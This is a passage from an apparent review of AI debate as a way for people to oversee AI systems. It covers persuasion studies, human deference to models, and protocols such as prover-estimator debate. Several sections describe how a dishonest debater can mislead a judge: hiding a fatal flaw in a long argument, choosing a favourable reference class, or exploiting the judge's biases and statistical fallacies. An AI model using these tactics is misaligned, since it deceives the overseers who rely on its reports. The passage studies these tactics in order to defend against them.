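These experiments measured how far one speaker moves one listener. The listener could object, but no informed opponent was there to point out which of the 37 claims were wrong. In a debate, the difference between the two sides matters, and equal word limits remove much of the advantage of length. But a debater can still pack a speech with short assertions. If refuting a claim takes three times as many words as making it, a debater who makes 12 claims leaves an opponent with room to refute four and no room for a case of their own. If all four refutations succeed,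 a judge who counts surviving claims will see eight against none, even though those four successes are a reason to doubt the other eight.

A study of lone persuaders can't show whether people judge in the second way. The debates in the experiment by Liu and colleagues include an opponent, but the average effect they report combines extra length with other styles. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. A judge who gives a verdict straight after the debate therefore decides when the effect is strongest.

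Better-supported arguments do not always win debates, at least with AI judges. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues, AI models won more debates when they argued for what they believed. Yet a separate AI judge, which compared individual arguments, rated those that went against the models' beliefs as clearer and better supported. One possible reason is that the debate judge shared those beliefs, since it tended to choose the same side of a question whoever was arguing.

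### Confident speakers

Listeners have some reason to believe a confident speaker, because people who know an answer usually sound surer than people who are guessing. But confidence is no guide when a speaker sounds sure of everything. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people assessing witnesses at first found the confident ones more credible. When part of the testimony turned out to be wrong, witnesses who had been confident about that part lost more credibility than those who had been unsure of it. The less confident witness could then seem more credible.

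This reaction makes sense if the listener is trying to judge how reliable a speaker's confidence is. Suppose half of all speakers are careful and are right 95 percent of the time when they say they are sure. The other half are bluffers, who say they are sure of everything and are right 60 percent of the time. Before hearing any errors, a listener should put the chance that an unknown speaker's confident statement is true at about 78 percent. A confident error is eight times as likely from a bluffer (40 percent against 5), so a single one lowers the chance that the speaker is careful from 50 to 11 percent. The listener should then put the chance that the speaker's next confident statement is true at only about 64 percent. A speaker who had admitted to being unsure would lose no credibility for the error in this example, because bluffers never admit to being unsure.

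Bluffing therefore works until somebody exposes a mistake. A lone adviser can bluff at little risk if the listener can't check anything, but a debater faces an opponent with a strong reason to look for errors. The judge must still be able to tell a real error from an alleged one. If the opponent says that a study doesn't exist and the speaker calmly insists that it does, the judge may believe whoever sounds surer. Quotations marked as genuine, like those in the reading-comprehension experiments, help because they let the judge settle some of these disputes without relying on how confident each side sounds.

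Confident wording does not seem to explain why AI systems out-persuade people. Earlier research had linked a language model's advantage to its use of words that express complete certainty. Hackenburg and colleagues found that their AI systems used fewer of these words than the human persuaders did, but also hedged less. Adjusting for both habits did not reduce the AI systems' advantage. This result is about the gap between AI and human persuaders, so it doesn't show that listeners ignore confidence.

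### Trust in a machine that is usually right

Real AI systems are right more often than the adviser in consultancy, and their users know it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied judges who had been told that a model was usually but not always right. The model answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, so a judge could score 75 percent by agreeing every time.

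In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-turn debate.

People's accuracy rose from 55 percent alone to 71 percent with the model's help, still significantly below the 75 percent the model scored by itself. Those who read both arguments reached 73 percent and the others 69 percent, but the two groups' improvements did not differ reliably.

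The two-sided arguments made people less deferential to the model. On average, questioning the model multiplied the odds people gave to its answer by about five in the group without the arguments and by about three in the group with them. On questions the model had got wrong, people who had read both arguments were right more often (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

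Such a gain adds less to overall accuracy than it seems to, because the model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. A method that raises accuracy by 12 points on those questions but lowers it by 4 points on the rest leaves overall accuracy unchanged. The researchers found no sign of such a drop here. Even a method that doesn't improve the overall score may be worth using if the questions the model gets wrong are the ones that matter most.

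People sometimes exposed the model's errors by questioning it. In 72 of the 192 cases where its original answer was wrong, the person chose correctly. In 40 of these, the person had got the model to contradict itself or had worked out the answer from its replies. In another 20, the model had argued for the right answer this time. Questioning would expose fewer contradictions in a more consistent model.

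The second experiment gave judges more time and let them check the answers they read. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer written by GPT-4, stated a new probability, researched online for about 20 minutes, and stated a final probability. Half of them also received a list of questions to research, written by GPT-4. That group was right 73 percent of the time and the other group 74 percent, which was not a significant difference. Experts thought only 39 percent of the suggested questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer.

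Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73 percent, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 88 and 90 percent, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored below 60. In the group that saw the answers without the list, the standard deviation was only 4 points. If people answered 48 equally hard questions independently, their scores would differ by about 6 points through luck alone. A spread this narrow around 74 percent is to be expected if most people were following the model.

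Research also made people more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Many said they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is weak evidence that an answer is right, but it can't justify a rise in average confidence in wrong answers. Suppose a judge is 75 percent confident in each answer, and a search exposes a wrong answer 40 percent of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. If a search finds nothing, the judge's confidence should rise to 83 percent. But across all the wrong answers, confidence should fall to zero after 40 percent of the searches, which would bring the average down from 75 to 50 percent.

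The rise therefore suggests that people gave too much credit to whatever fitted the model's answer, which is how Recchia and colleagues interpret it. Alternatively, a model may tend to go wrong on questions where the easily available sources are misleading, and those sources could also mislead an unbiased researcher.

### Deference and confirmation bias

Automation bias and confirmation bias are different errors. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is right and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what one already believes, wherever the belief came from. In the odds model, trust in the machine raises the starting odds that its answer is right, and confirmation bias then leads the judge to give less weight to evidence against that answer. Some deference is reasonable. For example, a person who knows nothing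 about Lojban should usually accept an answer from a source that is right three times out of four.

Asking people for a probability at each stage helps to separate their deference to the model, reflected in the change after they read its answer, from their handling of the evidence, reflected in the change after research. But everyone in the main groups knew that the answer came from an AI system. An experimenter would have to show the same answers labelled as AI and as human to find out whether people trust a machine more than they would trust a person with the same record.

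Deference can also make a method of supervision look better than it is. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to a language model answered difficult questions better than the model did alone or people did without it. They suggested that cross-examining the model helped. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly sent fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly). Accuracy was highest when people did not consult the model at all. They propose that people often answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

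That strategy can score higher than either partner alone, even if nobody evaluates an argument. Suppose a person knows 40 percent of the answers for certain, and the model is right on 60 percent of the remaining questions. Together they score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76 percent. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. The message counts are only indirect evidence for this, since harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. The pattern also did not appear in the part of the study that used long stories, where people had too little time to read the text and so rarely knew the answer.

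Hiding which answer the model prefers can prevent some of the judge's deference to it. When an experimenter assigns the sides, the judge learns nothing from which answer a debater supports. Recchia and colleagues point out that hiding the model's preference may be impossible in practice. A judge asked to decide whether an AI system is safe can guess what the system would say about itself, and may already be inclined to believe it.

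## Why a claim about probability is harder to judge than a yes-or-no claim

A judge may be only 70 percent sure that it rained in Lisbon last Tuesday, but a weather record will show whether it did. The claim that there was a 70 percent chance of rain is harder to check, because the number is in dispute and no record contains it. The difficulties that follow would affect even a judge with no stake in the answer, and they also allow every bias to influence the judgment more.

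### No single fact settles the dispute

A debate helps a weak judge by narrowing a large disagreement to a small one that the judge can check. In the game with the hidden photograph, a liar who says "cat" can lose the debate over one pixel. A claim about probability has no small, checkable detail that could refute it. If one forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain and another gives 40 percent, the day's weather is evidence about which forecast was better, but it comes nowhere near refuting either one. A dry day is twice as likely under the lower forecast (60 percent against 30), so it should double the judge's odds that the lower forecast was better. A rainy day should multiply the odds in favour of the higher forecast by 1.75.

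The debaters may also agree on every fact and still disagree about the probability. Suppose a town is building a library, and Alice and Bob are debating how likely it is to open on time. Alice points out that 14 of the town's last 20 building projects finished on time, and puts the chance at 70 percent. Bob says that only the five most expensive of those projects are comparable, that two of them finished on time, and that the chance is 40 percent. The judge can confirm that both counts are correct, but Alice and Bob still disagree about which past projects resemble this one, a problem known as the choice of reference class. Bob's cases may be more similar, but there are only five of them.

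A debater can search for a reference class that favors their side. If past projects differ in five yes-or-no features, such as whether the contractor was local, the debater can require, exclude or ignore each feature, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible groups. Some will show a high success rate by chance. An opponent can offer a different group, but the judge then has two accurate counts and no obvious way to choose between them.

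### How many outcomes it takes to separate two forecasts

Forecasters can show their skill over many questions, but it takes more questions than most people would guess. Suppose the true chance is 70 percent on every question in a series. One forecaster always says 70 and the other always says 60. When the event happens, the first has the lower Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) by 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07. When it doesn't happen, the first has the higher score by 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13. The better forecaster's expected advantage per question is

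0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The advantage on a single question varies far more than that. Its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.092. After n questions, the standard error of the average is 0.092 / √n, and the expected advantage equals two standard errors when

n = (2 × 0.092 / 0.01)² ≈ 340

The number of questions needed to tell which of two forecasters is better depends heavily on the gap between their forecasts. It is about 37 for forecasts of 70% and 40%, but over 1,300 for 70% and 65%. With fewer questions, luck can easily put the worse forecaster ahead.

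A judge who uses a single outcome to decide which of two forecasts was better can even be wrong most of the time. If the true chance of an event is 60 percent, a forecaster who says 70 percent is less accurate than one who says 60. But the higher forecast gets the better score whenever the event happens, so the less accurate forecaster will win about six times in ten.

Irving and Askell compare the search for good debate judges to research on forecasting, where they say much of the difficulty was assembling a large set of good questions. Debates make this harder because people have to write and read several pages of argument for each question.

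### What the question means

Judges may also interpret words such as "probably" and "likely" differently. One may take "probably" to mean anything above 50 percent, while another may expect at least 80 percent. If both correctly estimate the probability at 65 percent, they can still give opposite verdicts. An honest debater arguing that a claim is probably true doesn't know which standard to meet. The ambiguity also lets a dishonest debater use a weak meaning when defending a claim and a strong one when attacking one.

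In Irving and Askell's informal debate on whether two classes of computing problem, P and BPP, are "probably equal", the dishonest debater won because the lay judge misread the question. The debaters could point to a short piece of a mathematical definition on Wikipedia, but not to a page that answered the question. They wrote the transcript with little input from the judge, so that tone and hesitation would not give the liar away. As a result, the honest debater had no way of knowing about the misreading, which would have been easy to correct.

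The word "probably" may not have caused that mistake, but it makes such a question easy to misread. P and BPP are either equal or not, but the claim that they are "probably equal" is about how strong the available evidence is. A judge who hears that nobody has proved the two classes equal might take that as a refutation, although it is compatible with the claim.

In a second informal debate, the judge could ask questions throughout. The question, which had no proven answer, was how fast a quantum computer can solve satisfiability, the problem of determining whether any setting of a circuit's inputs makes its output true. The honest debater said there was "a high probability" that the time needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The liar said that a known method, Shor's algorithm, solves the problem quickly. All the judges identified the liar.

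This looks like a success for a probabilistic claim, but the honest debater hardly had to defend one. The judge preferred to discuss the liar's algorithm, and the debate ended on whether a step in it obeyed the laws of quantum mechanics. The honest debater calculated that the probabilities after that step would no longer add up to one, which was a contradiction that the judge could follow. If the liar had said only that a fast algorithm was fairly likely to exist, there would have been no algorithm to take apart. (Irving and Askell offer the transcript as an illustration and not as data.)

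### Answers near the middle

Good arguments about a settled yes-or-no question can move a judge's credence close to 0 or 100 percent, where small errors don't matter. When the right answer to a probabilistic question is 55 percent, better arguments only bring the judge closer to 55.

Suppose a judge has to say whether an event is more likely than not, and the judge's probability estimate has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the right answer is 55 percent, the estimate will fall below 50 about 31 percent of the time, because that takes an error of only half a standard deviation. If the right answer is 90 percent, an equally careful judge will make that mistake about three times in 100,000, because it takes an error of more than four standard deviations.

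Averaging the credences of many judges reduces random error, but it can make a shared bias more damaging. Suppose all the judges also lean 6 points against the claim. When the right answer is 55, a single judge falls on the wrong side of 50 about 54 percent of the time. The average of 100 judges settles close to 49, so it falls on the wrong side about 84 percent of the time. When the right answer is 90, the same bias lowers the average to about 84, which doesn't change the verdict. An experimenter who tested only clear cases could therefore conclude that the bias is harmless.

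Majority votes discard even more information. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell warn that their case for voting may not carry over simply to judgements of probability. If the right answer is 70 percent and the judges' estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 10 points, about 98 out of 100 judges will vote "likely". The near-unanimous vote shows that the chance is above 50 percent, but someone could easily mistake it for a sign that the claim is almost certain.

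### What the verdict rule rewards

Debaters who want to win will argue for whatever the verdict rule rewards, so the rule affects what the judge hears. Suppose Alice argues that an event is likely, Bob argues that it is unlikely, and the right answer is 70 percent. The judge's credence again has a random error of 10 points around some typical value, which the debaters try to move. The table shows how Alice's reward depends on that value under three verdict rules:

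| Judge's typical credence | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner decided at 50 percent: Alice's chance of winning | 50% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| Payoff equal to the judge's credence | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Alice names 70, Bob names 50, judge picks the closer: Alice's chance of winning | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |

Alice's reward keeps rising past 70 in every row. Bob receives whatever Alice doesn't, so he always wants a lower credence, and neither of them gains from stopping at the right answer.

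If Alice wins when the judge's final credence is above 50 percent and Bob wins when it is below, the two have unequal reasons to mislead. Suppose a fair debate would leave the judge at 70 percent. Alice is already almost certain to win, so she gains little from exaggerating. Bob can raise his chance of winning from 2 to 16 percent with a misleading argument that lowers the credence to 60 percent. If the right answer is exactly 50 percent, one of them must still be declared the winner, although neither deserves to be.

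If each debater's reward equals the judge's credence in their side, both always have a reason to exaggerate, because each percentage point is worth the same whatever the current credence. Debaters also lose by conceding. If Alice admits a weakness in her case and the judge's credence drops from 80% to an accurate 70%, she loses a tenth of the total reward. The judge may still end up near 70% when both sides exaggerate, because each will attack the other's exaggerations. But the judge has to work out the compromise alone, and any bias in weighing the two cases directly shifts the result.

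Under both rules, when the true probability is somewhere in the middle, such as about 70 percent, nobody argues for that number and explains why higher and lower ones are mistaken.

If each debater chooses a number, one of them may argue for the correct probability, but only if the judge would end up near the truth. A debater does best by naming the middle of the range where the judge's credence is likely to fall. If that middle is 70, a debater who says 70 will beat one who says 60 in about 69 percent of debates. If the correct number is 70 but a bias typically leaves the judge at 60, the debater who says 70 will lose about 69 percent of the time. Debaters who practised against such a judge would learn to say 60. Once both debaters have chosen, the one with the higher number also gains from every argument that raises the judge's credence, even beyond that number.

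Two skilled debaters might give the same probability, which would leave them nothing to debate. Irving and Askell would allow ties, and they expect many if honesty wins, because a debater who disputes a true statement would lose. But in the experiment on little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues deliberately kept their debaters' positions apart by making each argue from a fixed general belief. This is sensible when one of two statements is false, but when the right answer is 60 percent, two debaters who move towards the same position may be approaching the truth.

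### Proper scoring rules

If the outcome eventually becomes known, an experimenter can reward accuracy directly. A scoring rule is proper if people get their best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) lists the Brier score and cross-entropy (a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome) among the proper rules. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If someone believes that the chance is p and states q, the expected penalty is

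p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part on the right is beyond the speaker's control, and the second is zero only when q equals p.

Many scoring rules that seem natural are not proper, meaning that judges can expect to score higher by reporting something other than what they believe. Suppose an experimenter pays judges an amount equal to the probability they gave to the correct answer. A judge who believes 70 percent and says so expects 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, but the same judge expects 0.70 by saying 100 percent. The rule therefore rewards people for claiming certainty whenever they lean one way.

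An experimenter can also use a proper scoring rule in a contest. If Alice's payoff is Bob's Brier score minus her own, one side's gain is the other's loss, and each still does best by stating the right probability, whatever the other says. This is no longer true if a prize goes to whoever has the better score on a question. If the true chance is 70 percent and Bob says 70, Alice can say 71 and win every time the event happens. Bob's best reply is then 72, and so on up to 100.

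Even under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster's score depends a lot on luck. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark for language models' forecasts, gives an example of two forecasters with expected Brier scores of 0.24 and 0.40. The better score is only slightly below the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50 percent. It can't be much lower when events are hard to predict. Even someone who knows that an event has exactly a 60 percent chance of happening expects a score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

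Average scores also depend on which questions the experimenter includes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events that happen half the time and 50 about rare events that happen 5 percent of the time. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who predicts all the rare events perfectly but knows nothing about the others scores 0.125. Another, who knows nothing about the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the others, scores about 0.10. The second looks better, although predicting every rare event perfectly is extraordinary and perhaps more useful. The paper recommends also reporting calibration and a logarithmic score. It advises against using accuracy, which treats 51 percent and 99 percent as the same forecast, as the main measure for yes-or-no questions.

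None of these rules can produce a score until the outcome is known. Some outcomes won't be known for decades, and others never will be, such as whether a policy would have worked if a government had adopted it. An experimenter could instead score debaters against the judge's final credence, but debaters would then do best by predicting the judge's credence, including the effect of the judge's biases. Scoring them against a panel of experts would likewise reward predicting the panel.

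Experimenters can avoid the problem by setting the chances themselves. If a computer draws from a virtual urn in which 70 of 100 balls are red, the chance of red is exactly 70%, and the experimenter can measure the judge's error after a single debate. But such questions are artificial, and a short calculation may settle them, as with the gambles that Irving and Askell considered.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

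A yes-or-no question can also force a judge to reason about probabilities if the argument for the answer is long enough. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters could often build arguments containing a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which researchers call the problem of obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano had tested debates with human debaters and judges and fixed several other problems with the rules, but they had no fix for this one.

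In the standard example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that she is wrong, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find the factors. Alice divides all the smaller numbers that could be factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one range does but can't tell which. If he challenges a range at random, Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges, and he has to guess again. After several rounds, the judge will probably be checking a number that isn't a factor, and Alice will appear to have been right.

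Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and the debate ends with a check of whichever step the opponent challenges. An honest opponent who can only guess which step is false will lose 99 debates out of 100. In each of those losses, the judge correctly confirms that the challenged step is true but reaches the wrong verdict on the argument.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be fairly short while the version a person could check is too long for the system to produce. In that case, debaters cannot write out the whole argument. They can explore only one path through it, and a liar can hide the flaw on another.

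Bob wants to say that he is sure the argument fails, even though each step on its own is 90 percent likely to be true. The usual rules don't let him say this, because they require him to pick a step and call it false.

### Stating a probability for each step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, allow Bob to say exactly that. They first published the protocol in 2025, and the 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. The debate proceeds as follows:

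1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice's first reward is larger if Bob's probability favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then divides her claim into a few smaller ones.
3. Bob states how likely every combination of true and false is among the smaller claims, so he can say that exactly one is false without saying which. The rules compare his earlier probability with what the new ones imply, and Alice gains if she correctly predicted the direction of an inconsistency.
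4. Alice chooses the smaller claim on which she thinks Bob is most mistaken, and the process repeats from step 2 with that claim.
5. When the claims are simple enough, Alice says once more whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. A person then judges the last claim, and the rules compare Bob's probability with that verdict.

The final comparison works like a bet at Bob's odds. Suppose Bob says the last claim is 90 percent likely to be true, and Alice says this is too high. She gains 0.9 if the person finds the claim false and loses 0.1 if the person finds it true. If the chance really is 90 percent, she expects to gain nothing. If it is 80 percent, she expects to gain 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10, which equals Bob's error. So Alice can expect to gain only where she knows better than Bob.

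This removes the advantage of hiding a flaw. In the example with ten ranges, Bob gives each statement a 10 percent chance of being the false one. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the range she picks probably contains no factor. Bob's probability for it is then only 10 points off. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. Since Bob also gave her original answer a probability near zero, she earns almost nothing.

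Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob always has a strategy of this kind that takes only moderately more computation than Alice uses. How much more depends on q, the number of smaller claims in each step, because the bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy by repeatedly consulting the true answers, which nobody would have in practice, so training would still have to find the strategy that the proof shows to exist.

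An honest Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim that could come up, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if its conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each smaller claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies find effective. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies (a sixth of all the studies) would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 percent chance of being wrong.

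If an argument has 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100. A mathematical proof has this form, and Bob can defeat even a correct proof by expressing slight doubt about every step. The protocol then rejects a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this safer than accepting a false one, because nobody could distinguish the correct argument from a false one with the same structure. Their guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't ensure a correct verdict on any particular one.

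### A protocol without stated probabilities

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, still require stability but no longer ask Bob for probabilities. Alice says which smaller claims are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one of the claims at random, with chances calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that claim.

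In one example, Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support a statistical assumption. If most don't, she must have misdescribed at least a quarter of the papers she listed as supporting it. Bob then has at least a 25 percent chance of finding one of these by checking a single listed paper at random, and about a 94 percent chance by checking ten. If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, one misdescribed paper could reverse the conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can therefore object that her argument is too sensitive to a single error, even if her count is right.

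This protocol has stronger guarantees. Honesty is the best strategy for both debaters on every question, whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on such problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions. But the number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of rounds. When ρ is 4 and a debate has three rounds of division, a lie might be exposed in only one out of 4³ = 64 runs. The debate must therefore be run many times, though this is still far less work than checking all 99³, or nearly a million, final claims.

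Both proofs assume that the judge who rules on the final claim never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly rejects or accepts 5 percent of final claims at random. In the three-round example, an honest Alice would lose 5 percent of runs and a lying one might lose only about 6.4 percent. It would take thousands of runs to tell them apart with confidence. If the judge's errors are biased in a way Alice can predict, she can also divide her claims so that the debate tends to end on a claim the judge gets wrong.

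Neither protocol lets a judge determine whether the chance of rain was 70 or 40 percent. The main question still has a yes-or-no answer, and Bob's probabilities express his uncertainty about smaller claims that are themselves true or false. Both protocols are also least useful for close calls. In the case with 50 papers out of 99, as with a credence of 51 percent, a tiny error changes the verdict.

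### What researchers have tested

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe the first complete test of prover-estimator debate. They trained small language models, with between about one billion and eight billion parameters, on questions about long reading passages. Larger language models replaced the human judge at the end. After each round of debates, the estimator learned from its Brier score on the smaller claims, and the prover received rewards for exposing the estimator's errors.

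The models learned very little. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving, and the smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward remained negative or close to zero. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent at every level, even though it could read the passage.

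Guan and Hou conclude that rewards which favour honesty in theory may not teach it in practice, and that the failure wasn't merely a matter of scale. Their experiment is weak evidence for the second conclusion. They list the models' small size as a limitation, and a prover that can't divide a claim sensibly doesn't meet the theory's conditions. The debates were also shallow and contained no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation. Guan and Hou say their results don't refute the theory.

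In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), language models produce something like a debate on forecasting questions. One instruction tells a model to imagine a three-turn debate between two skilled sides, analyse their arguments and then state a probability. Another asks the model to think of several reference classes before it considers the details of the question. In the debate, one model writes both sides and judges them. The debate instruction describes the debaters as arguing in good faith, so neither has a reason to search for a reference class that favours its side or to exploit the judge.

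No published experiment seems to have compared how well people judge debates about probabilistic claims with how well they judge debates about yes-or-no claims. In the studies of contested facts by Rahman and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, judges rated their confidence from 0 to 100, but every statement they judged was either true or false. The results show how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy, but not whether people can tell a good argument for 70 percent from a good argument for 40 percent.

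An experimenter who knows an urn's contents could test this directly by giving two groups of judges the same evidence about the urn. One group would hear a debate about whether a ball already drawn was red, and the other a debate about whether the chance of red had been 70 or 40 percent. The experimenter would need to compare each group's credences with those of an ideal reasoner who had the same evidence. Counting only right answers would be unfair to the first group, because even a perfect judge who knew the urn was 70 percent red would be wrong about the ball's colour 30 percent of the time.

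## The mistakes judges make with statistical arguments

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell ask whether debates about statistical questions make it "too easy to lie with statistics". They may not, because many misleading uses of statistics rest on a mistake that an opponent can expose with a little arithmetic, even when nobody can look up the true probability, such as the chance of rain on a given day. But the mistake often feels more natural than the correction. Most experiments on these mistakes gave people a problem and no opposing argument, so we know more about how easily people fall for them than about how often a rebuttal would succeed.

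### Forgetting how rare something is

Suppose 1 percent of people have a certain disease. A test comes back positive for 90 percent of those who have it and 9 percent of those who don't. Many people would say that someone who tests positive is about 90 percent likely to have the disease, but the right answer is about 9 percent.

The calculation is easier to follow with counts of people than with percentages. Out of 1,000 people, 10 are ill, and 9 of them test positive. About 89 of the 990 healthy people also test positive. So of the roughly 98 people who test positive, 9 are ill. Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies.

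In the odds model, the positive result has a strength of 0.90 / 0.09 = 10, so it raises the odds of illness from 1:99 to 10:99. Someone who answers 90 percent has ignored the starting odds, or base rate, a mistake psychologists call base-rate neglect. One likely reason is that "how many ill people test positive?" sounds much like "how many people who test positive are ill?", and the problem gives the answer to the first question.

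Experts make the same mistake. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer, Gaissmaier and colleagues, 2007) describes 160 gynaecologists who answered this question about breast-cancer screening, with the same three percentages and a choice of four answers. Only 21 percent chose the right one, slightly fewer than the 25 percent expected from guessing.

In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) asked American federal magistrate judges how likely it was that carelessness had caused a barrel to break loose and injure someone. In the problem, barrels broke loose 90 percent of the time when workers secured them carelessly and 1 percent when they secured them properly, but workers were careless only once in 1,000 times. The chance of carelessness was therefore about 8 percent. About 40 percent of the judges picked the correct range, 0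 to 25 percent, and about as many picked 76 to 100 percent.

A dishonest debater could say that the test catches 90 percent of cases and that this patient tested positive. Both statements are true, and an honest opponent can answer by counting how many of the 98 people who test positive are ill. But the first debater might then reply that the patient has symptoms, and that 30 percent of people with those symptoms have the disease. With that base rate, a positive test would make illness 81 percent likely. The debaters now agree on the arithmetic but dispute which reference class to use for the patient.

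A low base rate can also make a useless model look accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of AI in the courts, gives the example of predicting which arrested people will reoffend. If fewer than 5 percent do, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time. A debater can truthfully call this model "95 percent accurate", so the opponent should point out that it identifies none of the people who reoffend.

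### The prosecutor's fallacy

The same confusion arises in court when forensic evidence matches a defendant. Suppose a hair from a crime scene matches the defendant's, and 2 percent of people have hair that would match. A prosecutor might say there is therefore only a 2 percent chance that the defendant is innocent. This is the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the chance that an innocent person would match (2 percent) for the chance that a person who matches is innocent.

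A defence lawyer might also make a mistake by arguing that the hair shows almost nothing because 20,000 people in a city of a million would match. Almost none of those people have any other evidence against them. If the other evidence puts the chance of guilt at 10 percent, and the culprit's hair is certain to match, the match multiplies the odds of guilt by 50 and raises the chance to about 85 percent. The prosecutor would put that chance at 98 percent, and the defence lawyer would leave it at 10 percent.

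Thompson and Schumann (1987), in *Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials*, gave mock jurors the same match statistic in two different wordings. When jurors read that an innocent person would have a 2 percent chance of matching, 22 percent of them committed the prosecutor's fallacy. When they read that 2 percent of people would match, or 20,000 in a city of a million, only 4 percent did.

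In a second experiment, mock jurors read mistaken arguments from both lawyers about a blood type shared by 1 percent of people, or about 2,000 in a city of 200,000. About 29 percent accepted the prosecutor's argument and about 69 percent accepted the defence's. Hearing both sides doesn't protect a judge from error if neither gives the right analysis. Using natural frequencies doesn't guarantee sound reasoning either, since the defence's count of 2,000 people is a natural frequency and most jurors accepted the bad argument built on it.

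### Long chains of likely steps

If an argument needs ten independent steps and each is 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A judge who examines the steps one at a time may find each convincing and end up nearly 90 percent sure of the conclusion. Adding a step can make the argument more vivid and therefore more believable, even though it can't make the whole argument more likely to be true.

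In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman named Linda who had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85 percent chose the second answer, which is a conjunction error because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, so the figure probably overstates how many were confused about probability.

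Asking for counts instead of percentages reduced this error too. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65 percent of people gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25 percent did so when asked how many out of 100 men belonged to each group.

An honest debater can respond to a long chain of reasoning by asking the judge to estimate the probability of each step and multiply the estimates. But a dishonest debater can use the same method against a sound argument. If a claim is 90 percent likely and someone splits it into ten independent, equally likely steps, each step should be about 99 percent likely. A judge who cautiously gives each one 90 percent will put the whole claim at about 35 percent and reject it.

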